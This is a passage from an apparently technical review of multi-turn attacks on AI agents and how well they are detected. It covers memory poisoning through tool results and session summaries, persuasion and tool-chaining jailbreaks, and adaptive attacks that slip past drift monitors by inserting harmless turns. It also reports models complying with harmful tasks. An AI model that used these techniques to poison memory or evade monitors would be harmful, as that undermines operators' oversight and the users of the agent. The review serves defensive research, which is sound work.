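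An agent might distrust a claim on a web page, but the same claim comes back from memory as something the user supposedly wants. This may be why Claude did so much worse here than against task injection. The comparison isn't exact, because although Jiang and colleagues confirmed that GPT-5.1 refuses the risky tasks, other models might carry out some of them without poisoned memory. Repeating the user's request reduced Claude's rate to 8.1%, so the notes seem to have much less influence when the actual request is in front of the agent.

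*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) sorts memory attacks into six classes. Two store commands, one unconditional and the other conditional. A third stores false facts that fit an organisation's policies, and a fourth stores false precedents, such as a record that an earlier payment went through without approval. The last two target the summaries an agent makes when it compresses its history and the saved procedures it follows for recurring tasks.

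The benchmark behind this classification scores storage and retrieval separately. To do harm, a false note has to pass both stages, and then the agent still has to act on it:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{stored}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

If the agent stores 90% of the false notes, retrieves half of those at the right moment and acts on 40% of the ones it retrieves, the attack succeeds 18% of the time. The "attack success rate" in this benchmark counts only storage, so a reported 90% could correspond to 18% in a study that measures harmful actions.

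The records an agent retrieves depend on what else is in its memory. If the memory is empty before the attack, every record the agent finds comes from the attacker. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) therefore compares an empty memory with one that already contains six records. It also varies how many hostile prompts the attacker sends and how many records the agent retrieves. *MemoryDojo* (2026) tests more realistic conditions. It links tasks from AgentDojo's four domains (office work, travel, banking and Slack) into series of sessions with one shared memory, plants hostile text in a single tool result, and can add long stretches of harmless conversation. Researchers can then follow the effects of that one result over many sessions.

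The attacker doesn't need direct access to the agent's memory. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studies false memories about the user that an assistant picks up from a document, web page or code repository. These memories can lie dormant before resurfacing in several later conversations. In *Zombie Agents*, the attacker reaches the agent only through web content the agent reads during a harmless session. Results from one product may not carry over to another. *Bad Memory* (2026) found that the success of such attacks and how long the planted text survives vary substantially with the system, the model, the attacker's goal and the order of sessions.

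Decomposition also works on memories. In *MemPoison*, Gao (2026) reports that defences which check each record as the agent saves it can admit records that become harmful only when the agent retrieves them together, or when a particular trigger appears. For example, one record might state that finished reports belong in a shared folder, and another that the folder is for documents meant for an outside partner. Each is an ordinary office note, but an agent that retrieves both while filing a confidential report may share it outside the company.

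A study in *IEEE Access* examined when such attacks become visible, using 2,614 simulated attack trajectories against agents with memory. The trajectories fell into four groups, which the researchers call chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. One of the researchers explains in Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* that some attacks looked like normal behaviour for much of the interaction. Evaluations of individual steps could miss slow drift and backdoor triggers in particular until their effects appeared in later interactions. He compares the memory to an employee's notebook in which someone has secretly written that a certain person's requests are already approved, a note that has no effect until that person asks for something.

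The trajectories were simulations built for the study, and the Russian technology site iXBT points out in *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* that they can't show how common these attacks are in practice. But they do show that testers may miss an attack if they see nothing wrong soon after the agent reads a hostile text and stop there.

The same article describes a demonstration by Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, using an agent on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for building AI applications. Text that the agent read from outside altered the summary of its session, and the summary carried hostile instructions into later sessions. According to iXBT, the problem affects any system in which unchecked content can change what an agent stores, not just Bedrock. If an agent loads its summary at the start of every session, the attacker doesn't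 have to wait for a relevant request to bring up the false note. Deleting the original page or email doesn't help once its contents are in the summary. The operator has to find and remove the stored text, which is much easier if the system records where each memory came from.

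## Tests of detectors that read the conversation

In AgentLAB, the single-request filter Llama Guard hardly reduced the success rate of persuasion by the user, which fell from 74.0% to 71.0% on GPT-4o. To filter hostile text in tool results, Jiang and colleagues instead used a small DeBERTa language model trained to recognise malicious instructions. It reduced the success rate on GPT-4o from 79.9% to 12.7% for task injection and from 79.2% to 13.3% for objective drifting. The claim that single-request filters miss gradual attacks is therefore better supported for attacks by users than for attacks through tool results.

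### Single-request filters on gradual attacks

The averages over all six models show the same contrast, with two exceptions:

| Attack | Filter | GPT-4o, no filter | GPT-4o, filter | Six models, no filter | Six models, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion by the user | Llama Guard | 74.0% | 71.0% | 56% | 53% |
| Tool chaining by the user | Llama Guard | 94.1% | 64.7% | 91% | 54% |
| Objective drifting | DeBERTa | 79.2% | 13.3% | 56% | 15% |
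| Task injection | DeBERTa | 79.9% | 12.7% | 54% | 12% |
| Memory poisoning | DeBERTa | 63.3% | 31.6% | 51% | 38% |

Llama Guard stopped many more of the tool-chaining attacks than of the persuasion attacks, even though each step of tool chaining is supposed to look harmless. One of the benchmark's demonstrations suggests why. The user has the agent save a holiday plan, add an appendix, look up a friend's address and email her the file. The tool calls are ordinary, but the appendix consists of bomb-making instructions, so a filter can catch the attack by reading only the message that contains them. In the persuasion demonstration, the user poses as an auditor, and every message reads like office correspondence.

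By contrast, the safety reminder in the system prompt worked better against persuasion than against tool chaining, and not only on Claude. Averaged over the six models, it reduced persuasion's success rate to 24% but tool chaining's only to 72%. An operator might therefore benefit from using both defenses, though Jiang and colleagues tested them separately.

The DeBERTa filter's success against objective drifting is also unexpected, because semantic pressure needn't contain a command. A classifier trained on malicious instructions may well recognise two features of the attack, however: some of its strategies openly override the user's rule, and the texts in the task injection demonstration contain forged speaker tags. The filter did much worse against memory poisoning, where the attacker had already revised the planted statements to look innocent.

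Jiang and colleagues don't describe adapting any attack to these filters, and they report no false-alarm rates. Without those rates, the DeBERTa results can't show whether that filter is practical to use, because a filter that deleted every tool result would stop all injections but leave the agent useless.

*Break Me If You Can* (Kulshreshtha, Su and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks that use a single request with conversational ones. Checking every turn, Llama Guard 3 prevented 72% of the PAIR attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and 56% of the TAP attacks. Both methods keep refining a single request. For conversational attacks, it prevented 37% with ActorBreaker, 32% with X-Teaming and 27% with SLIP, a new attack in which the target model itself brings the conversation closer to the harmful request.

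In tests by Kulshreshtha and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 reduced SLIP's success rate on GPT-5.1 from 98.6% to 34.7%, so it must have classified some of the messages as unsafe. This contradicts their argument that no turn-by-turn defence can detect SLIP, even in principle, because each turn is harmless by itself.

### A detector with a memory

DeepContext, the detector by Albrethsen and colleagues, updates a memory of the conversation at every turn:

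1. A fine-tuned BERT model, a small language model often used for classifying text, converts the user's message into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning. Words that are typical of attacks get more weight.
2. A gated recurrent unit, a neural network with a memory, combines this embedding with what it has kept from earlier turns.
3. A classifier takes both the updated memory and the embedding of the current message, and gives the probability that the conversation is an attack.

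The classifier receives the current message directly so that an openly harmful request raises an alarm even when the memory changes slowly. Each number in the memory changes according to

$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\,h_{t-1} + z_t\,\tilde{h}_t$$

Here *h*<sub>*t*−1</sub> is the old value, *h̃*<sub>*t*</sub> is a proposed new one, and the gate *z*<sub>*t*</sub> lies between 0 and 1. With the gate at 0, the memory keeps all of the old value. With the gate at 0.1, it keeps 90%, and after ten such turns about 35% of the original is left. The network recalculates the gate at each turn, so it can learn to retain information about a suspicious question through many turns of small talk.

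Albrethsen and colleagues trained the detector on 437,058 conversations, about a fifth of them malicious. They tested it on 210 multi-turn attacks and 800 harmless conversations and report its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. They don't report false-alarm rates, but these follow from the other figures. DeepContext caught about 174 of the 210 attacks. If those made up 86% of its alarms, there were about 28 false ones, or 3.5% of 800. The last column of this table uses the same calculation:

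| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 | False-alarm rate (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 3.5% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 5.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 3.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano with a judging prompt | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 3.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 5.9% |
| AWS Prompt Attack Guardrails | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 19% |
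| Azure Prompt Shield | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 1.8% |

DeepContext caught 28 percentage points more of the attacks than GPT-5 Nano, with nearly the same false-alarm rate. A more sensitive threshold alone therefore does not explain its lead.

A detector that flagged every conversation would have an F1 of 0.34 on this test, which is higher than Azure's score and only slightly lower than Amazon's. The two cloud products also caught almost nothing in a separate test with single harmful requests, so they probably look for something narrower than harmful intent, such as attempts to override an application's instructions.

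Albrethsen and colleagues also gave four of the language models either the whole conversation or only the last five turns. With only the last five turns, Llama Guard 4's F1 was 0.51 instead of 0.42, GPT-5 Nano's was 0.65 instead of 0.58, and Granite Guardian's was 0.67 instead of 0.65, while Qwen3Guard's stayed at 0.51. Albrethsen and colleagues think that the harmless turns dilute the signs of an attack. F1 alone can't confirm this, because it doesn't show whether the models missed more attacks or raised more false alarms. But giving a filter the full history doesn't by itself make it better at detecting gradual attacks.

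The comparison comes from the security company Highflame, which developed DeepContext. Two collections that supplied training data also supplied a third of the test attacks and a quarter of the harmless test conversations. The detector hadn't seen these conversations, but it may have learned the style of each collection. The attacks were also longer, with a median of 7 turns compared with 4 for the harmless conversations, so a detector could score higher by flagging longer conversations. Albrethsen and colleagues mention false alarms on complicated function calls, which are routine for an agent.

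### How many alarms are real

DeepContext's precision of 0.86 comes from a test in which about one in five conversations was an attack. If *π* is the share of attacks in actual traffic, *R* the recall and *F* the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, then among 100,000 conversations DeepContext would catch 83 of the 100 attacks and flag about 3,500 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only about 2% of the conversations it flagged would be attacks.

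For half of the alarms to be real at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.08%, or one in 1,200 harmless conversations. A test with 800 harmless conversations can't establish such a low rate, because even if the detector had raised no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 0.37%. Researchers would need about 3,600 harmless conversations without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is low enough.

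How an operator can use such alarms depends on how much harm a false alarm does. If each alarm ended the session, the service would cut off about 42 honest users for every attacker. If an alarm only asked the user to confirm the next payment, 3.5% of honest sessions would involve one extra click. Albrethsen and colleagues propose milder responses for future work, such as restricting what the model may access or asking a person to check.

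A second check on the flagged sessions would also help. If it caught 90% of the attacks that reached it and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless sessions, about 75 real and 35 false alarms would remain of DeepContext's roughly 3,580, so about two thirds would be real. This assumes that the two detectors make independent mistakes, but both may well wrongly flag the same session, such as a security engineer's.

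### Attention instead of a memory

In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) at the security firm Zscaler replace the recurrent memory with attention, which lets a model compare all the turns with one another and weight each by its importance. Their detector first encodes each turn separately into a summary. A small transformer, the type of network behind language models, then reads the summaries and can look back at individual words. On 5,856 jailbreaks and 8,182 harmless conversations, the detector caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks with a false-alarm rate of 2.8%.

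The researchers also trained a version that averages the encoded turns. It caught only 75.6% and raised false alarms on 4.6% of the harmless conversations. Both versions use the same type of encoder, so the difference in results is good evidence that how a detector combines turns matters.

The comparison with prompted language models is less fair. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 78.3% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 5.8%, but it had no training for this test. Hu and colleagues had trained their detector on 98,626 conversations, including harmless ones from UltraChat, WildChat, ShareGPT and OASST2, which also supplied harmless conversations for the test. The researchers removed duplicates and conversations with the same opening or closing messages, but the remaining ones still resemble the training data more than a new customer's traffic would.

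The training labels are also a problem, because a training conversation was labelled a jailbreak if any of the model's replies contained harmful content. The detector may therefore have learned partly to recognise harmful replies, and at test time it sees every reply except the last. Hu and colleagues don't measure how early it could raise an alarm, which matters for an agent because an alarm after the harmful tool call may be too late.

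The detector also cuts every turn to 256 tokens and keeps only the last 24 turns. This may be enough for most chats, but a web page or log file that an agent reads can be far longer than 256 tokens, and most of it would never reach the detector.

### Measuring drift

Kulshreshtha and colleagues' Semantic Drift Monitor measures how close each turn comes to harmful subjects by comparing the turn's embedding with the average embedding of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench, a similar collection. It flags a conversation if the highest similarity so far, the average similarity or the increase since the last turn exceeds a threshold.

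The monitor detected 76% of SLIP attacks on GPT-5.1 when its thresholds allowed false alarms on at most 5% of harmless conversations. The attacks used goals from AdvBench, so the monitor's reference point was partly an average of the requests it had to detect. A real attacker's goal might be much further from that reference point. The test also covered only one type of attack.

SLIP succeeded against GPT-5.1 26% of the time under the monitor. In Kulshreshtha and colleagues' other experiments on the same model, it succeeded 34.7% of the time under Llama Guard 3 and 17.6% when the system prompt told the model to put safety first. These figures don't support their description of the monitor's result as far better than any turn-level defence. Kulshreshtha and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for Llama Guard, so it may have raised more or fewer false alarms than the monitor.

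### Forecasting harm

An operator would prefer an alarm before the harmful turn. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces RECAST, which estimates how many turns remain until a conversation becomes harmful. RECAST converts each message and reply into an embedding, combines recent turns with relevant older ones, and tracks how the result changes. A transformer then estimates the probabilities that harm will appear one, two or three turns later, or not within three turns.

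The risk score is the total probability of harm within three turns. If the model gives probabilities of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25 for the next three turns, the score is 0.55. With a threshold of 0.5, this score raises an alarm even though harm at the next turn is unlikely.

RECAST warned of 88.3% of the failures in the test, on average 2.41 turns ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 12.3%. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced false alarms from 18.6% to 9.8%, but it also reduced the share of failures it warned of from 91.8% to 85.7%. Many of the harmless conversations were attacks that Lin and colleagues had rewritten to serve a safety purpose, so the false-alarm rate would probably be lower in ordinary traffic.

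The false alarm rate also rose with conversation length. The detector flagged 5.3% of harmless conversations of up to three turns and 19.3% of those with eight or more. Lin and colleagues had matched the lengths of harmful and harmless training conversations, so the increase probably reflects the extra chances for a mistake rather than the detector having learned to associate length with attacks. Agents often work for dozens of turns, and none of these tests shows the false alarm rate in sessions that long.

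RECAST did much worse as a live defence than you would expect from its forecasting test. Against four conversational attacks on three models, it reduced the average success rate from 71.5% to 45.9%. If it had warned of 88.3% of the successful attacks and each warning had stopped the attack, the rate would have fallen to about 8%. The live attacks may have differed from the conversations in the forecasting test, or the attackers may have recovered after a warning. Adding Qwen3Guard to filter the remaining replies reduced the rate to 40.4%.

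### Prompting a model to judge the history

A detector doesn't necessarily need training. THRD, the system that Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, describe, prompts a language model to make three judgements. One prompt rates the current message from 1 to 5, another asks whether the conversation as a whole shows malicious intent, and the last asks whether the model's reply could help an attacker later. THRD combines them as

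$$F_i = R_i + \left(1 - \frac{R_i - 1}{4}\right)\sqrt{\alpha J_h^2 + \beta J_r^2}$$

*R*<sub>*i*</sub> is the rating of the current message. *J*<sub>*h*</sub> is positive if the history looked suspicious at the previous turn, *J*<sub>*r*</sub> is positive if the reply did, and each is otherwise zero. *α* and *β* set their weights. The history counts fully when the current message gets a 1 and not at all when it gets a 5, because a 5 is reason enough to refuse. If the total has not fallen over three turns, THRD adds a penalty. If the total exceeds 3.5, the system refuses the message and everything after it in the conversation.

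Ma and colleagues tested THRD on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B against X-Teaming and Tempest, an attack that explores many branches of a conversation. The attacks succeeded between 73% and 100% of the time without a defence, and between 0.2% and 4.0% with THRD.

Removing THRD's judgement about the history raised X-Teaming's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 1.6% to 26.1%. The order of the turns seems to have mattered much less. In a test with Tempest, shuffling the history raised the success rate from 0.7% to 1.3% on Qwen and from 0.8% to 1.2% on Llama. THRD apparently benefits more from the content of earlier turns than from how the conversation developed.

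To measure wrong refusals, Ma and colleagues used XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as questions about how to kill a computer process. Adding THRD raised the refusal rate from 9.6% to 12.4% for Qwen and from 16.0% to 18.8% for Llama. But XSTest uses single prompts, so it doesn't measure how often a long harmless conversation would trigger the penalty for a total that doesn't fall. One such mistake would also block the rest of that user's session.

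THRD's judgements took 15 seconds per turn with Qwen and 22 seconds with Llama on one consumer graphics card. For an agent job of thirty turns, they would take 7.5 to 11 minutes in total.

The table compares the five detectors. Its last column uses the earlier calculation for one attack in 1,000 conversations.

| Detector | What it reads | Attacks caught | False alarms | Computation per turn | Real alarms |
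|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | User messages and a learned memory | 83% | 3.5% | 19 milliseconds | 2.3% |
| Hu and colleagues' detector | Up to 24 turns, cut to 256 tokens each | 92.1% | 2.8% | A 278-million-parameter encoder and a small transformer | 3.2% |
| Semantic Drift Monitor | Similarity of each turn to harmful prompts | 76% | 5% | One sentence embedding | 1.5% |
| RECAST | Messages and replies, recent and older | 88.3% | 12.3% | 48 milliseconds | 0.7% |
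| THRD | The whole conversation, using prompts | Success cut to 0.2–4.0% | 12.4% and 18.8% of single prompts | 15–22 seconds | – |

The detectors were tested on different attacks and harmless conversations, so the table doesn't show which is best. For instance, RECAST's harmless conversations were probably much harder to classify than DeepContext's.

### When another team repeats the test

Lin and colleagues included THRD in their own comparison, and attacks succeeded against it 45.7% of the time. The two studies' results can be compared most directly for the X-Teaming attack on Llama-3-8B. With THRD in place, Ma and colleagues measured success rates of 0.2% and 1.6%, depending on the list of harmful goals, while Lin and colleagues measured 45.9%. A stronger attack is unlikely to explain the difference, because without a defence X-Teaming succeeded somewhat less often in Lin and colleagues'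 study (77.6%) than in Ma and colleagues' (86.7% and 92.0%).

The studies used different sets of harmful goals, though both drew on AdvBench. They may also have judged success or set up THRD differently. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that THRD depends on the reasoning ability of its judging model. Lin and colleagues were testing it as a competitor to their own detector and may have put less effort into configuring it. Without knowing which difference mattered, an operator can't assume that the lower figures would hold in a new installation.

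Highflame and Zscaler's results have had no such check in the studies discussed here, and both companies tested their own detectors.

### The right alarm for the wrong reason

A classifier's test score can also understate how well it works in use. Sheoran and Hao had GPT-4.1-mini read their medical conversations and name the type of harm each message might lead to: harmful advice, misdiagnosis, unlicensed practice, misinformation, discrimination or no harm. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% at the first turn to 48.5% at the fourth.

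But the classifier still recognised nearly all the messages as dangerous. It labelled only 1% to 7% of them harmless, and this share didn't rise steadily as the conversation went on. The share it put in the wrong category of harm rose from 3.7% to 50.0%. In two thirds of these mistakes it chose unlicensed practice, probably because a patient who keeps pressing for an answer starts to sound like someone asking for a prescription. Confusing one harm with another doesn't matter for a detector that only has to decide whether to raise an alarm.

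When the classifier found a risk, the system put a safety tag naming the category and the expected behaviour before the patient's message. With these tags, the share of unsafe replies fell from 77.7% to 46.1% at the second turn and from 78.8% to 26.6% at the fourth.

The classifier labelled few attack messages harmless, so nearly all of them received a tag. Sheoran and Hao didn't test putting a general safety reminder before every message instead. Such a reminder might achieve much of the same effect without a classifier, especially since half of the tags at the fourth turn named the wrong risk. AgentLAB's reminder reduced persuasion on GPT-4o from 74.0% to 39.3%, which makes this plausible.

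The same classifier also flagged 45 of 100 harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet, which Sheoran and Hao tested as an alternative, flagged 16 and missed fewer harmful ones. The harmless prompts came from XSTest and were chosen because they resemble harmful requests, so the rates would probably be lower for ordinary patients' questions. A false alarm also does less harm here than in THRD, which would refuse to continue. Here the patient still gets an answer, from a model that has just read a warning.

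### Attackers who know the detector

Real attackers can respond to a detector by trying again in different words, which a test using recorded attacks doesn't capture. Jiang and colleagues credit Nasr, Carlini and colleagues' *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) with introducing attackers that explicitly change their strategy to counter a defence. According to its subtitle, stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A low success rate for attacks written before a detector existed is therefore weak evidence that the detector will work once attackers know about it.

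Among the conversation-level detectors here, only the Semantic Drift Monitor was tested against an attack modified to evade it. Kulshreshtha and colleagues added unrelated harmless exchanges between the steps of the SLIP attack. This raised the attack's success rate from 26% to 43% and roughly doubled the number of queries it needed.

They explain that the harmless exchanges keep both the average similarity and the increase from one turn to the next low. Their example supports only the claim about the average. Its similarities are 0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.6, 0.15 and 0.8, where 0.1 and 0.15 belong to the harmless exchanges. Adding those two exchanges reduces the average from 0.50 to about 0.38, but the largest increase between turns rises from 0.2 to 0.65. A monitor with a stricter threshold for sudden increases might catch the changed attack. It would also flag honest users who change the subject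 abruptly, so the operator would have to measure the false-alarm rate again.

Lin and colleagues kept two attacks, ICON and X-Teaming, out of RECAST's training data. This is a useful test of whether the detector recognises unfamiliar methods, but neither attack was designed to evade it. Ma and colleagues concede that attacks optimised against THRD's prompts or scores could work better, and that intent spread over much longer conversations could be harder to detect. Hu and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work.

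An adaptive test has to specify what the attacker learns. An attacker who sees the detector's score can tell whether each rewording brings him closer to the threshold. If he learns only whether the service answered, he needs more attempts, but Sun and colleagues' attackers succeeded nearly every time with only that information. Once THRD refuses, it keeps refusing for the rest of the conversation, so the attacker gets no further feedback there, but he can open a new conversation. Limiting new conversations or accounts would then help the defence as much as a better classifier.

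## Measurements inside the model, and detectors built on them

The conversation-level detectors tested so far use the text of a session. A detector can also use the numbers a model computes while processing that text. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Qwen3-8B, for example, uses 4,096 numbers per token. Each hidden state also reflects the text before its token, so the last token's hidden state roughly summarizes the whole context.

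Researchers look for a direction in these numbers that represents "unsafe". Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and harmful texts averaged (5, 4) while harmless ones averaged (2, 0). The difference, (3, 4), points from harmless to harmful, and scaling it to a length of 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). A detector can score any text by its projection on this direction, which means multiplying each number in the text's hidden state by the matching number in the direction and adding the results. The average harmful text scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2, and the average harmless one scores 1.2.

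The label "unsafe" comes from the researchers, who chose the two sets of examples. If their harmful texts also contained more commands, the direction would partly measure commands.

### The same reply in different contexts

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, used hidden states to propose an explanation for Crescendo's success. They compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a version trained with circuit breakers. This training changes the hidden states for harmful text so much that the model can't continue it properly and sometimes produces gibberish. The method's developers had found that single-request attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time on the circuit-breaker version and 64.2% on the original model.

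The goals and judges differed, so 3.8% and 54.2% aren't strictly comparable. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe 20 attempts for each of ten goals, but most of their rates aren't multiples of 5%, so some attempts must be missing from the count. The protection also varied by goal, with the attack success rate falling from 55.6% to 7.1% on one and rising from 52.9% to 62.5% on another.

The automated judges didn't always apply the researchers' definition of success, so Bullwinkel and colleagues carried out five successful attacks by hand and studied those. They kept the text of each final, harmful reply fixed and varied how much of the conversation came before it. A small neural network then classified the hidden state of each token in the reply as harmful or harmless. It was more than 99% accurate on single requests and their replies.

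The classifier tended to mark fewer tokens as harmful when the model received more of the conversation. In four of the five cases, adding one earlier exchange sharply reduced the share of tokens marked. Replacing the conversation with the direct request raised the share, although the reply was identical. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that no message in a Crescendo attack moves the hidden state into the region that leads to a refusal, so the model keeps answering.

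They also pasted each conversation into a single user message, which hardly changed the classifier's results. The effect doesn't seem to depend on the model recognising the earlier replies as its own, which counts against part of Russinovich and colleagues' explanation, that models give particular weight to text they generated themselves. Preventing the model from using the content of those replies made the final reply look more harmful in some conversations but made little difference in others.

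With only five cases, four sharp drops would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 28% to 99%, even if the sample were random. It wasn't random, because the researchers wrote the attacks themselves and kept only successful ones. They included no failed attacks or harmless conversations of the same length, so the pattern may not be specific to successful attacks. The classifier was also trained only on single exchanges, so it might mark any long conversation as harmless because it looks unlike the harmful examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure it measures how the model itself represents harm.

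### Adding up movements

Wang and colleagues built a detector for agents, DART, that follows the hidden state through a whole session. It reads the state of the last token at one layer, first after the system prompt and then after each new piece of context. A piece is a user message or a tool result, together with whatever the agent wrote just before it. Each piece moves the hidden state by some vector. DART's safety direction is the average movement in attacks minus the average movement in harmless sessions, and the projection of a movement on this direction is the piece's score:

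$$r_i = (h_{i+1} - h_i)\cdot u, \qquad A_t = \sum_{i=0}^{t} r_i = (h_{t+1} - h_0)\cdot u$$

Here *h*<sub>0</sub> is the hidden state after the system prompt, *u* is the direction, *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is the score of one piece and *A*<sub>*t*</sub> is the running total. DART raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the hidden state starts at 2 along the direction, and three pieces of context take it to 3, 5 and 9. Their scores are 1, 2 and 4:

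$$(3-2) + (5-3) + (9-5) = 9 - 2 = 7$$

The positions in between cancel, so the total depends only on where the hidden state started and where it is now. DART therefore keeps no information about earlier text beyond what the model's hidden state retains. If a suspicious piece scores 4 and a later harmless one scores −4, the two scores cancel, though the total may already have set off the alarm before the harmless piece arrived.

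When DART raises an alarm, it uses the separate scores to find the cause. It quotes the highest-scoring piece to the agent and tells the agent not to carry it out.

### Why ordinary tool use adds up too

Suppose again that hidden states have two numbers, and that a harmless piece of context moves the state by (1, 0) on average while a hostile piece moves it by (4, 4). The difference is again (3, 4), so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). A hostile piece scores 5.6 along this direction and a harmless one scores 0.6, so they are easy to tell apart individually. But ten harmless pieces add up to 6.0, which is more than the score of one hostile piece.

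DART corrects this by removing the part of its direction that points the same way as the average harmless movement. In the example, this leaves (0, 1). Harmless pieces then score 0 on average, and the hostile piece scores 4.

Individual harmless pieces still differ from the average. A search result, for example, may move the state quite differently from a short user message, so DART also finds and removes the directions in which harmless movements vary most. All of this happens before deployment, so it doesn't slow the detector.

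Wang and colleagues measured the effect on *ASEval* (2026), a benchmark that inserts harmful instructions into otherwise harmless sessions of tool-using agents. A session averages 6.7 pieces of context, of which 1.8 are hostile. In a diagnostic test on Qwen3-32B without the correction, harmless pieces averaged a score of −28. The running total fell from the start, so it was highest at the first piece in all 40 attacks, usually before any hostile text had arrived. The running total had an AUROC of 0.48, about chance, although the scores of single pieces reached 0.79.

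The results for Qwen3-8B, in the agent's actual use, show how much each part of the correction contributes:

| Removed from the direction | AUROC | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.71 | 33% | 0% |
| Average harmless movement | 0.75 | 45% | 20% |
| Average and the largest variation | 0.91 | 72% | 0% |
| Average and the 15 largest variations | 0.96 | 78% | 0% |

The average harmless movement depended mostly on how far into the session a piece arrived. The main variations separated tool results from user messages, and one tool from another. A piece's length explained little of the average or the variations, so DART wasn't just measuring how much text the agent had read.

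### Results on six open models

Wang and colleagues fitted a separate direction for each of six open-weight models and set the threshold so that about 10% of harmless calibration sessions would exceed it. They tested each model on ASEval and MT-AgentRisk, using 40 attacks and 40 harmless sessions per benchmark. The attacks in MT-AgentRisk spread a harmful task over several user messages.

| Model | ASEval attacks caught, uncorrected | ASEval attacks caught, corrected | MT-AgentRisk false alarms, uncorrected | MT-AgentRisk false alarms, corrected |
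|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33% | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 75% | 12% | 5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 75% | 15% | 5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12% | 85% | 35% | 17% |
| Mistral-24B | 40% | 60% | 28% | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10% | 78% | 30% | 17% |

On MT-AgentRisk, DART caught every attack on every model, with an average false-alarm rate of 12%. Attack success fell from 84% to 25%, compared with 55% under ToolShield, a defence that gives the agent safety notes about its tools in advance. On ASEval, attack success fell from 97% to 52%. The corrected detector raised no false alarms there, but each model was tested on only 40 harmless sessions, so the true rate for any one model could plausibly be as high as 7%.

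DART detected all of the MT-AgentRisk attacks, but a quarter still succeeded because some models complied despite the reminder. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B did so in about half of the attacks, while Llama and Mistral refused every time. The reminder also reduced the share of harmless sessions that ended without a refusal from 93% to 85%, so roughly two out of three false alarms led to an unnecessary refusal.

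These success rates depend only on whether the agent's final response is a refusal. If an agent completed a harmful step before the alarm and then refused to continue, the run would count as a successful defence.

The perfect detection on MT-AgentRisk is also weaker evidence about gradual attacks than it seems. The uncorrected direction also caught every attack, and many of the alarms came after only one piece of context, before anything could accumulate. DART may have responded to the subject or style of the opening message, which it could have learned from other attacks in the same benchmark. To test whether it detects accumulation, researchers would need attacks and harmless sessions with the same opening messages.

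ASEval comes closer to this, since each attack has a harmless counterpart from the same original session. Even there, 13% to 16% of the flagged attacks crossed the threshold before the first hostile piece arrived. A 78% detection rate would therefore include only about 66% to 68% of attacks flagged after they had begun. DART was better at finding the hostile text. On five of the six models, the highest-scoring piece was hostile in 78% to 83% of cases, compared with 22% to 30% by chance.

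### When the reminder backfires

Quoting hostile text to an agent can make it obey that text. Wang and colleagues also tested DART on InjecAgent, where a single tool result contains the attack. On the benchmark's data-theft tasks, the reminder raised attack success from 33% to 87% on Qwen3-8B and from 7% to 38% on Llama-3.1-8B, but reduced it to zero on Qwen3-14B. Each of these rates comes from only about 15 cases, but the increase on Qwen3-8B is large. They think the smaller models read the quoted command as their latest instruction.

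When a placeholder replaced the suspicious tool result, attacks succeeded at most 9% of the time on every model tested, including those on which the reminder had backfired. But agents usually completed fewer of the users' tasks than with the reminder, because the removed result might also contain information they needed. Stopping the session prevented all the attacks but left most tasks unfinished.

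This remedy doesn't work when the user is the attacker. Removing one of their messages removes a request they really made, and the remaining messages together may still make up the harmful task.

### What the direction responds to

Wang and colleagues tested what DART had learned from attacks in tool results by changing the inserted text and keeping its surroundings the same. On Qwen3-8B, the detector flagged none of the long, harmless passages without a command. It flagged 100% of the malicious commands, but also 98% of the harmless ones. At this threshold, it was detecting instructions where none belonged, whether or not they were dangerous.

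The scores still contained some information about harm. Malicious commands averaged 21.5 and harmless ones 8.6, but the threshold was low enough to include both. A direction fitted to distinguish the two groups separated them well.

A detector that responds mainly to commands could miss semantic pressure, such as the durability claim in the shopping demonstration. Wang and colleagues didn't test such attacks.

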